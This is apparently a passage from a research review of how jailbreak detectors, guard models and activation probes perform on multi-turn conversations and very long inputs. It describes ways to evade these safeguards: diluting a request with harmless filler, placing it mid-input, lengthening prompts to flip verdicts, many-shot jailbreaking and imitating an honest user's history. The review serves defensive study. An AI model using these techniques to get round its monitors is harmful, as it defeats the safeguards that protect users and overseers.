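Some of the gain probably comes from how Qiu and Li built the detector. They developed it on complete prompts that contain both the key and the encoded request. By the last turn, the accumulated history looks almost exactly like one of those prompts, whereas a turn containing one line of a key looks like none of them. The experiment therefore also compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

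The result also varied with the encoder's training. After the first phase, JDPI flagged every conversation, with or without history. Qiu and Li then refined the encoder in five rounds, and the figures in the table come from the last. History lowered the false-positive rate after every round, but it lowered the false-negative rate after three rounds and raised it after two. An ordinary classifier using the final encoder flagged every conversation, with or without history.

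General-purpose guards did worse with history on attacks of the same type. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, tested NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, and a simpler "LLM Judge" of their own. Both use a language model to judge whether a message is harmful. One version of each guard received only the current message, and the other also received the conversation history. Again, a flag on any message blocked the whole attack. The false-positive figures in the last two columns are not broken down by version.

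| Guard and model | Attacks missed without history | Attacks missed with history | Harmless flagged | Harmless with toxic words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

With GPT-3.5, both guards missed more attacks when they read the conversation, by 17 and 12 percentage points. With GPT-4, NeMo caught every attack, but only because it blocked nearly all messages. Its instructions forbid "garbled language", which describes any message in cipher, harmless or not. The judge with GPT-4 did distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. It caught every attack even without history, so history couldn't help it catch more. History could still have reduced its false alarms, since it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations for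 their toxic words, but the combined figures don't show whether it did.

Broomfield and colleagues also gave the guards each attack as a single long prompt. The GPT-4 judge missed 14.1% of these prompts but caught every attack when the same text was split across several messages. One likely reason is the any-turn rule, which gives a guard another chance to flag the attack with each extra message. Broomfield and colleagues suspect that the guards often react to harmful-looking words rather than to the meaning of the text. Such words stand out more in a short message than in a long one. Both language models are now several generations old, and a current one might well decode the cipher.

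### A detector that does better without history

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of history more systematically. It used GradSafe, a detector that needs access to the protected model's weights. GradSafe attaches a short compliant reply, such as "Sure", to the user's message and calculates how the weights would need to change to make that reply more likely. This change, called a gradient, tends to point in a similar direction for unsafe prompts, so GradSafe scores a message by how closely its gradient matches the average for known unsafe prompts.

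GradSafe was designed for single prompts. To apply it to conversations, Sheta and colleagues joined consecutive user turns into windows of one to seven, scored each window, and kept the highest score. In a separate version, they joined all the user turns and scored them once. They left out the assistant's replies because the detector was meant to stop a request before the model answered.

The attacks were 537 conversations in which people tried to get a model to produce harmful content. For comparison, Sheta and colleagues drew 2,000 WildChat conversations with a similar spread of lengths. They also ran Crescendo automatically on 200 harmful goals; 149 runs succeeded, and the other 51 stopped because of a limit on prompt length. The table gives the AUC for each amount of history.

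| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.57 | not reported |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | not reported |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, more history made the detector worse. With the threshold set to flag 10% of WildChat conversations, it caught 51% of the human-written attacks when given single turns and 32% when given the whole history. History also hurt in conversations with at least seven user turns, where the AUC was 0.86 for single turns and 0.74 for the whole history.

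Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, the weakening of a harmful signal when a detector scores it together with much harmless text. The gradient for a window reflects everything in it, so each unrelated turn pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. They tried three corrections, including one that subtracted the contribution of the earlier context and another that removed directions typical of harmless conversation, but all three made detection worse. Subtracting the context apparently also removed some of the evidence of harm.

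Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen2.5-7B, where using the whole history gave the highest AUC. That reversal is of limited use because all the AUCs were close to chance. With the threshold again set to flag 10% of WildChat conversations, using the whole history caught 9.7% of attacks, slightly fewer than random flagging would, while using single turns caught 14.5%. History improved the ranking on average, but not in the range where a company would set its threshold.

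The Crescendo results are more worrying, because an AUC of 0.32 means that a successful attack usually scored lower than an ordinary conversation. The attackers wrote in a calm, formal style and seldom stated what they wanted, while real WildChat users argued, role-played and asked about sensitive subjects. The harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which GradSafe didn't process. Length may also have contributed, because a longer conversation has more windows that might produce a high score. Half of the Crescendo attacks had three user turns or fewer, but almost two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had more than three.

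Reversing the detector to flag low scores wouldn't help, because it would then miss most of the human-written attacks. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, did even worse on Crescendo when it read only the user's turns, with an AUC of 0.14 for single turns and 0.19 for the whole history. Meta designed it to check the model's responses as well, so this wasn't a fair test of its normal use, but the result suggests that the user's side of a gradual escalation contains very little that a detector can use.

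### How a threshold failed on real conversations

Sheta and colleagues first tested the detector on 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. Scoring three-turn windows separated human-written attacks from these conversations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations, but the same threshold flagged 90.9% of WildChat conversations. Scoring the whole history produced a similar increase, from 15.3% to 90.7%.

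The threshold only had to separate attacks from polite small talk, so any value between the small talk's scores and those of most attacks seemed to work. Most real conversations scored above the threshold. The synthetic conversations were also short, mostly two turns, so they had few windows that could score high. Sheta and colleagues didn't remove the WildChat users who really were trying to jailbreak the model, but those users can't explain why nine in ten conversations were flagged.

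The mix of data probably also pushed the threshold down. With 537 attacks and only 183 harmless conversations, flagging a few more harmless ones is a small drawback if it catches a few more attacks. In real traffic, harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks, so the same tradeoff would be very bad.

A better threshold would have recovered only part of the loss, because the AUC also fell from 0.98 to 0.76 on the real conversations. Thresholds also didn't carry over between models. When Sheta and colleagues used the threshold set on synthetic data for Llama on Qwen, it flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations.

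### Encoding each turn separately

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe a detector built at the security company Zscaler that reads the whole conversation without joining it into one text. A small language model first encodes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens per turn, and marks whether the user or the assistant wrote it. This produces a summary of the turn and a representation of each token. A second network then compares the summaries of up to 24 turns, so it can detect a steady escalation or a return to something the assistant refused earlier. It can also use individual words from any turn. The detector reads the assistant's earlier replies but not the final one, so it can run before that reply is sent.

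Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested it on 14,038 others. The harmless conversations came mostly from public collections such as WildChat and UltraChat. The researchers also added hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that closely resemble attacks, for example because the questions gradually become more advanced. The detector caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model used for comparison, caught 78.3% with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that read the last four turns as one text caught 36.2%.

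These comparisons favour the specialised detector, because it had trained on many of the same attack strategies and kinds of harmless conversation as the test data. A fairer test of how to combine turns is to compare versions of the detector with parts removed, which all use the same model to encode the turns.

| How the detector combined the turns | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
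| Compared turn summaries and looked back at words | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Only compared turn summaries | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Only looked back at words | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averaged the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Averaging gave every turn the same weight and missed about three times as many attacks as the full detector. Comparing the summaries caught most of the missed attacks, but this alone nearly doubled the false alarms. Hu and colleagues explain that harmless instructional conversations can follow the same pattern as an escalation, for example when a student asks harder questions each time. Looking back at the words helped the detector distinguish the two, and about 185 fewer of the 8,182 harmless conversations raised an alarm.

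The experiment compares ways of using history but includes no version that reads each message alone, so it doesn't measure how much history adds. A false-positive rate of 2.8% is also high for a detector that screens all traffic.

Hu and colleagues examined which turns influenced the final score using the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of its input. In harmless conversations, the first three turns received about 40% of the weight in the comparison of turns, while in attacks more of the weight went to later turns. They suggest that the detector uses the assistant's early replies to confirm that a user's purpose is harmless. Attention weights are only a rough guide to why a network reaches a verdict, but if this interpretation is right, an attacker could make an attack look less suspicious by starting with harmless messages. The training data did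 include 903 attacks with a single harmful turn late in a harmless conversation, just under 2% of all the attacks.

### Why the results disagree

Qiu and Li joined the user's turns into one text, as Sheta and colleagues did, but history helped JDPI and hurt GradSafe on Llama. Much of the difference comes from the attacks. In a cipher attack, the harmful request exists only when the key and the encoded text are read together, so a detector that sees one turn has almost nothing to find until the turns are joined. The human-written attacks often have a turn that is alarming by itself, and joining it with the others makes it stand out less. In Sheta and colleagues' data, 146 of the 537 human-written attacks are classified as direct requests.

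The detectors also differed in the material they learned from. JDPI's encoder had trained on assembled cipher prompts, while GradSafe's reference direction came from single unsafe prompts. NeMo and the judge had no special training on ciphers, and with GPT-3.5, adding history made them less accurate on the same kind of attack that JDPI handled better with history. More text helps only if the detector can work out how the parts fit together. Sheta and colleagues tried building GradSafe's reference direction from multi-turn attacks, but in a small trial the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. The right examples may therefore not be enough if the method combines all the text into one score.

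Seeing the assistant's turns probably matters most when a user escalates gradually. If the user asks only for "more detail" on the last answer, the harm is in what the model has already written. Hu and colleagues' detector can read that answer, unlike GradSafe. Exchange classifiers also read the reply the model is currently writing. How much the replies contributed to Hu and colleagues' result is unclear, because their detector also differs from GradSafe in its training, attacks and way of combining turns.

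False-positive rates are even harder to compare, since each study chose its own harmless conversations. JDPI's rate fell to zero on harmless ciphers without toxic words but stayed at 45% on those with them. GradSafe's rose from under 9% to over 90% when real users replaced synthetic ones. Hu and colleagues' 2.8% comes from a mixture of public chats and hard negatives, and the detector was trained on both. None of these figures can be used to predict whether a detector would flag the developer who asks about an exploit after an hour of debugging.

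Measuring how much history helps a legitimate user, and how much it helps an attacker who imitates her, would require holding the final message fixed while changing the history, as the toxic-comment studies did. The detector would score her question alone, after her own hour of work, and after an impostor's imitation of that work. The drop from the first score to the second would show how much history helps her, and the drop from the first to the third would show how much of that help an attacker can get. The toxic-comment studies measured only the first drop, using human readers whom nobody was trying to fool.

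## Experiments on how long inputs change a detector's errors

A simpler experiment keeps a request the same and surrounds it with unrelated, harmless text. Such text can't explain or excuse the request, so an ideal detector would ignore it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how far guard models fall short of this ideal. They took harmful and harmless passages from 17 benchmarks and added Wikipedia text around each one to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 open guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness. The table shows five.

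| Guard model | Harmful caught, 256 words | Harmful caught, 32,768 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

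Every guard caught fewer harmful passages in the longest inputs, and recall fell by 50 percentage points on average. False alarms also fell in 11 of the 15 model settings. A company that tracked only false alarms would think that longer inputs had improved Llama Guard 3, when in fact the guard was flagging less of everything. (WildGuard's false alarms rose because it often gave unreadable answers to the longest inputs, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors.)

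The same could happen with real conversation history. A guard might clear the developer after an hour of debugging because of what the conversation shows about her work, or only because the conversation is long.

General-purpose language models also flag less when they read more at once. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, one comment at a time. It called 37% of them toxic when only 11% were, so it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. They then gave it numbered lists of randomly chosen comments and asked which were toxic. The share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it missed more of the toxic comments. They suggest that a list helps the model estimate how many comments are toxic, but not identify which ones. The comments in a list were unrelated,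 so any drop in false alarms did not come from understanding the context.

### Dilution and length

To separate dilution from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Average recall on these inputs fell from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768. With Wikipedia text as filler, it fell from 76% to 25%, so dilution accounts for most of the loss. In another test, they hid the filler from six guards, and recall on long inputs rose from 48% to 70%.

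Filler from real conversations had a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues surrounded the passages with WildChat conversations, average recall for the six guards fell from 69% at 256 words to 44% at about 2,000 words and 27% at 32,768. With source code, it fell from 84% to 66% and then 49% at the same lengths. An hour of debugging can easily exceed 2,000 words. Wikipedia text on the same subject as the passage weakened detection by 2 to 4 points less than random text did.

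Recall also depended on where the harmful passage appeared. In prompts of 16,384 words, it was about 31 points higher when the passage came first or last than when it came in the middle. That should help a guard that checks a user's latest message, which comes last. But at 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end dropped from 55% to 31%.

Length can change a verdict even without dilution. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small guard models with 22 million to 596 million parameters. Developers typically train such guards on inputs of at most 512 tokens. The researchers lengthened 100 short malicious prompts while preserving their meaning. Five of the nine guards changed verdicts from malicious to harmless, at rates from 8% to 92%. For these five, the first change came at an average length of 2,600 to 9,400 tokens, depending on the guard.

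He and colleagues did not test any defences. They point out that limiting a guard to the first 512 tokens would remove the rest of the context and leave later text unchecked. Long inputs can also work against attackers by confusing the model they want help from. Adding unrelated harmless text got 92 prompts past one guard. GPT-4.1 mini had complied with 63 of these in their original form but only 30 of the longer versions.

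Larger and newer models also have this problem. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Reminders to look for such actions only partly helped.

### How a probe combines its scores

Dilution is easier to analyse in an activation probe, because the probe scores every token separately and then combines the scores with a fixed formula. János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several such formulas in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026. Their probes check the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not its reply, for requests for help with cyberattacks.

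In most of the designs, a small neural network processes the model's internal state for each token, taken from a layer halfway through the model, and the probe then computes a harm score v for the token. Some designs also compute a weight w, which determines how much the token counts. For an input of n tokens, the four main formulas are:

mean = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

attention = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

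maximum = the largest of v₁, v₂, …, vₙ

rolling windows = the largest attention score of any 10 consecutive tokens

The weights are exponentials, so one token can count hundreds of times as much as another. Most of the probes have ten "heads", each with its own learned scores, and add up the heads' results.

Suppose the threshold is 0, harmful tokens score +4, other tokens score −1, and a harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a non-harmful one. The table compares a short prompt containing 100 harmful tokens, a very long input containing the same 100 tokens, and a long harmless input in which one token with ordinary weight happens to score +4.

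| Formula | 100 harmful tokens out of 200 | 100 harmful tokens out of 900,000 | One stray token out of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5, flags | −1.0, misses | −1.0, passes |
| Attention | 3.97, flags | −0.92, misses | −1.0, passes |
| Maximum | 4, flags | 4, flags | 4, false alarm |
| Rolling windows | 4, flags | 4, flags | −0.5, passes |

Attention weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. The harmful tokens receive 99% of the total weight in the short prompt and under 2% in the long one, because the weights of 899,900 other tokens add up. Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but each added token is another chance for a false alarm, as each added turn is. Rolling windows are a compromise, since a single odd token can't raise its window's average much unless it also has a large weight.

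A probe that takes a maximum still uses the conversation history. The model computes each token's internal state from that token and the text before it, so earlier turns can change the score of a later request. Harmless text added after the request can't lower that score.

### Results on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short inputs, including 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They then tested them on nine sets of data. Four contained harmless inputs:

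- 33,132 short coding prompts, mostly from ordinary traffic
- short cybersecurity hard negatives, such as questions about past breaches or requests to check one's own code for flaws
- artificial conversations about security that resemble an escalating attack but never become malicious
- 812 long inputs, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding public code to ordinary coding questions.

The other five sets contained attacks. One had short requests, another had conversations that escalate over several turns, and a third had harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code. The last two disguised the short requests, one with known jailbreaks and the other with rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their harmful requests also appeared in the training data.

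The table gives the error rates on the long inputs. The three Gemini models followed a written instruction to judge whether each input was an attack.

| Detector | Harmless long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 1.23% | 3.03% |
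| Maximum probe, 10 heads | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% |

The attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs because it flagged almost no long inputs at all, including attacks. It missed only 9.98% of short attacks. The 20-head maximum probe instead raised too many false alarms on long inputs, flagging 82.14% of long ordinary prompts compared with 1.12% of short ones. A stricter threshold reduced these false alarms, but the probe still flagged 23.4% of harmless long inputs in an earlier analysis that penalised misses less heavily.

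Training the attention probe on long inputs fixed most of its errors, so the formula can work if the probe learns suitable weights. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the internal states for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe was almost as accurate without any long training examples. So was a probe from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it, although the search used some long inputs to rank the designs. After trying about 2,500 designs, it arrived at one that also relies on maxima and that flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs and missed 4.76% of long attacks.

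These inputs are far longer than most conversations, and the added code isn't meant to make the request look innocent. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector ignores irrelevant text, not how well it uses relevant history.

### Checking a long input in pieces

A guard model can also check an input in small parts. The simplest method cuts the text into chunks, checks each one separately and flags the whole input if any chunk looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues tried this with six guards. At 256 words, with the whole input in one chunk, the false-positive rate was 14%. At 32,768 words, it was 35% with 64 chunks and 75% with 512 smaller ones. Real inputs would probably have caused even more false alarms, because a group of guards had screened the Wikipedia text used as filler and removed anything that looked unsafe.

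Choosing the chunk size based on the input's length worked better. Across the whole benchmark, it raised the guards' average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 65 to 82. The false-positive rate still rose from 17% to 29%, and the longest inputs needed almost three times as much computation. Recall on a set of many-shot jailbreaks rose from 74% to 100%, but that set contained no harmless inputs, so it can't be used to measure how many innocent users the method would block.

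The second remedy leaves the text whole and adjusts some of the guard's attention heads, which determine which parts of the text a model draws on. Some heads in each guard concentrate on harmful passages at every input length. Sharpening the focus of these heads raised the F1 score to 76 and the false-positive rate to 22%, with less extra computation. A company can do this only if it has access to the guard's internals.

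Fixed chunks can also cut a request in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that uses overlapping windows to reduce this risk. With 4,096-token windows that advance 2,048 tokens at a time, a 10,000-token input needs about four checks. More overlap makes the guard less likely to miss a request at a boundary, but the extra checks take more compute and can raise more false alarms.

Chunks have another disadvantage for honest users. A probe's 10-token window still reflects earlier text through the model's internal states, but a guard that reads a 64-word chunk has no access to the rest of the conversation. If the developer's question about her bug falls into a different chunk from the program, the guard can't use the program to clear her.

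### Errors on conversations about security

The tests most relevant to the developer are the two sets of multi-turn conversations in the Gemini study, where both the harmless users and the attackers talk about security.

| Detector | Harmless conversations flagged | Attack conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.67% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.11% | 20.85% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 11.48% | 26.25% |
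| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 4.92% | 29.34% |
| AlphaEvolve probe, early version | 1.64% | 33.20% |

Each detector in the table that flags fewer harmless conversations also misses more attacks. None of the 16 detectors in the study kept both error rates below 19%. Training on long inputs almost eliminated misses on attacks buried in code, but it did little for escalating conversations, where the difficulty is recognising what the user is working towards.

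The false-alarm rates are also less precise than they look. The paper doesn't state how many harmless conversations it tested, but all the reported rates are multiples of 1/61. If the set had 61 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 12 and the selected probe 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't test the detectors on the last message alone, so it can't show whether the earlier turns helped.

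The choice of threshold contributed to the false alarms on security conversations. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. The team chose these numbers because attacks are rare, it wanted almost never to flag ordinary users, and it considered occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable.

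The team set each probe's threshold to minimise this figure on separate validation data, which contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. Lowering the threshold was worthwhile if it caught at least ten more percentage points of attacks for every extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts. Hard negatives therefore did not affect the threshold, and their weight mattered only when the team scored the finished probes. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, 6.71% of short security questions and 11.48% of harmless security conversations.

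The earlier analysis, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, shows how much depends on this choice.

| Error of the rolling-window probe | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short security questions flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
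| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Attack conversations missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

With the lower weight, false alarms on security conversations fell by about six-sevenths, but the probe missed 50% more attack conversations. Kramár and colleagues rejected this version because it missed too many attacks. Some of the difference may come from training, since the team also used the weights to choose which of 100 training runs to keep.

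### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The team also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model judges only the inputs in between. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many inputs score between the thresholds.

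A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of cases went to Flash, although an appendix to the paper puts the share at about 3%. Sending more cases made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was very high or very low. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap. The team also tried different thresholds on the test data to make the comparison, which probably makes the best result look slightly too good.

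In the cascade, a question from a user like the developer goes to the language model only if the probe's score falls in the uncertain range. The language model therefore can't correct the probe when it wrongly scores her question above that range or an attacker's request below it.

Disguised attacks make such low scores more likely. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42.46% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues counted a rewritten attack only if the protected model's answer was still at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. They say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite other researchers' argument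 that preventing such attacks may be impossible. They present probes as a supplement to other safeguards, including measures applied to the user's account.

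## Attack experiments on models primed by earlier text

An attacker gets harmful help only if the assistant complies and no classifier stops the exchange. Earlier text can weaken both safeguards by making the assistant less likely to refuse and by lowering the score that a separate classifier gives the request. The tests with Wikipedia filler and added code measured the effect on classifiers, but most attack studies measure only refusals, so their success rates don't show how many attacks a separate classifier would miss.

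Text that makes a model more likely to comply doesn't always help a harmful request evade detection, or vice versa. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that supplying the first words of the assistant's reply cut four small models' refusal rates to 5% or less, although a probe reading the user's request still classified it as harmful. He et al. added harmless text to malicious prompts, which got the prompts past a guard model but made GPT-4.1 mini comply less often.

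### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), the best-known study of weakened refusals, filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The attack had only recently become possible because the amount of text a model could read at once had grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more in little over a year.

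Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers to requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens. In a separate test of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). The examples didn't have to cover the subject of the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone didn't get harmful answers to requests about deception, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception.

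The attack's effectiveness followed a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, with the logarithm averaged over many questions. C measures the model's initial resistance, α measures how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. The table uses made-up values, with α at 0.5 and K at 0, to show what happens when training doubles C but leaves α unchanged.

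| Examples in the prompt | Chance of harmful answer, C = 8 | Chance of harmful answer, C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

Doubling C almost eliminates the risk from a single example, but the attacker can compensate by using four times as many examples. Training would stop the attack at every length only if it brought α close to zero or raised K.

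Anil and colleagues found the first pattern when they tried to fix the problem with training. Ordinary safety training raised C and left α about the same. Training a model to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples had the same effect when they tested it on prompts with up to 30. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that this kind of training "merely delayed" the attack.

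The likely reason is that the attack uses in-context learning, an ability developers want to keep. It lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without retraining. Performance on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions improved along the same kind of curve, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from harmful examples too. Training a model to ignore the pattern in a prompt could therefore make it worse at legitimate work.

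However, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples of the attack, paired with appropriate refusals, substantially flattened the curve. The 2024 result may therefore reflect the particular training that Anil and colleagues used.

Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better in one test. With 205 examples and requests about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding demonstrations of refusals lowered this rate to 54%, while adding warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Anthropic describes its more successful defences as "classification and modification of the prompt", but the paper attributes the drop to 2% to the warnings, so that figure does not measure how well a classifier detects the attack. The paper does not establish how the warnings affect ordinary requests.

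All these figures concern the assistant's refusals. A separate classifier should recognise many-shot prompts fairly easily, because they contain dozens or hundreds of harmful exchanges. Chen and colleagues' guard models caught most of the ones they processed, and checking the prompts in pieces caught the rest.

Newer models resist jailbreaks much better, at least when researchers average over many kinds of attack. In *SoK* (2026), a review of models released from 2023 to 2025, the lowest average success rate was about 17%, for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three later Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Among the prompts each model answered, an automated search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8,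 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Single-attempt persuasion attacks succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively, so Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than Fable 5.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

An attacker who imitates an honest user would not fill the conversation with harmful exchanges. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether other text could also weaken refusals. They gave versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained an instruction and a large amount of filler, and ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests. They repeated each test five times with the examples in a different order, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

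Prompt length affected attack success more than the number of examples did. When Kim and colleagues filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, success rates followed similar curves and rose sharply near the maximum length. But when the prompt included a manipulative instruction, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit.

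Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better at every length. Ordinary prose worked better than harmful exchanges on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Meaningless placeholder text matched or beat the harmful examples on Llama. The subject of the examples made little difference, whereas Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that variety helps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

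The filler experiments all included an instruction that tried to manipulate the model into a different role, so these results don't show that harmless text alone gets a harmful request answered. In the initial experiments with harmful examples, the models largely resisted when the instruction was innocuous, and became more vulnerable mainly near the maximum length. An honest user's history contains no manipulative instruction, and a careful impostor would probably leave it out too, because a classifier could spot it.

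Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, only harmful examples increased the attack success rate. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. This comparison covers a single model, but it suggests that safety training can teach a model to recognise harmful examples without protecting it from long prompts in general.

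The study is more relevant to harmless history than the original attack is, because its filler gives a classifier nothing to flag. An impostor's hour of ordinary chat resembles these harmless exchanges more than it resembles 256 answers to harmful questions. Such a chat could also weaken both safeguards at once, since guard models miss more harmful passages when a lot of text surrounds them.

Suppose an assistant complies with 5% of harmful requests in short prompts and a classifier misses 20% of them. If the errors are independent, 1% of the requests get past both. If long harmless text raises the rates to 20% and 60%, then 12% get past both, which is twelve times as many even though each safeguard fails only three or four times as often. These numbers are only an illustration, because Kim and colleagues measured the assistant's answers and didn't measure whether a classifier would have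 blocked the same prompts. Still, a company that relaxed its classifier after a long harmless history would be doing so when the assistant may also be less likely to refuse.

### Attackers who keep asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a language model play a user who pursued the same harmful goal turn after turn, whereas in the filler experiments the model read one long prompt all at once. The simulated user and the assistant were copies of the same model with different instructions. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with a request for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, such as doses, and a request about building weapons.

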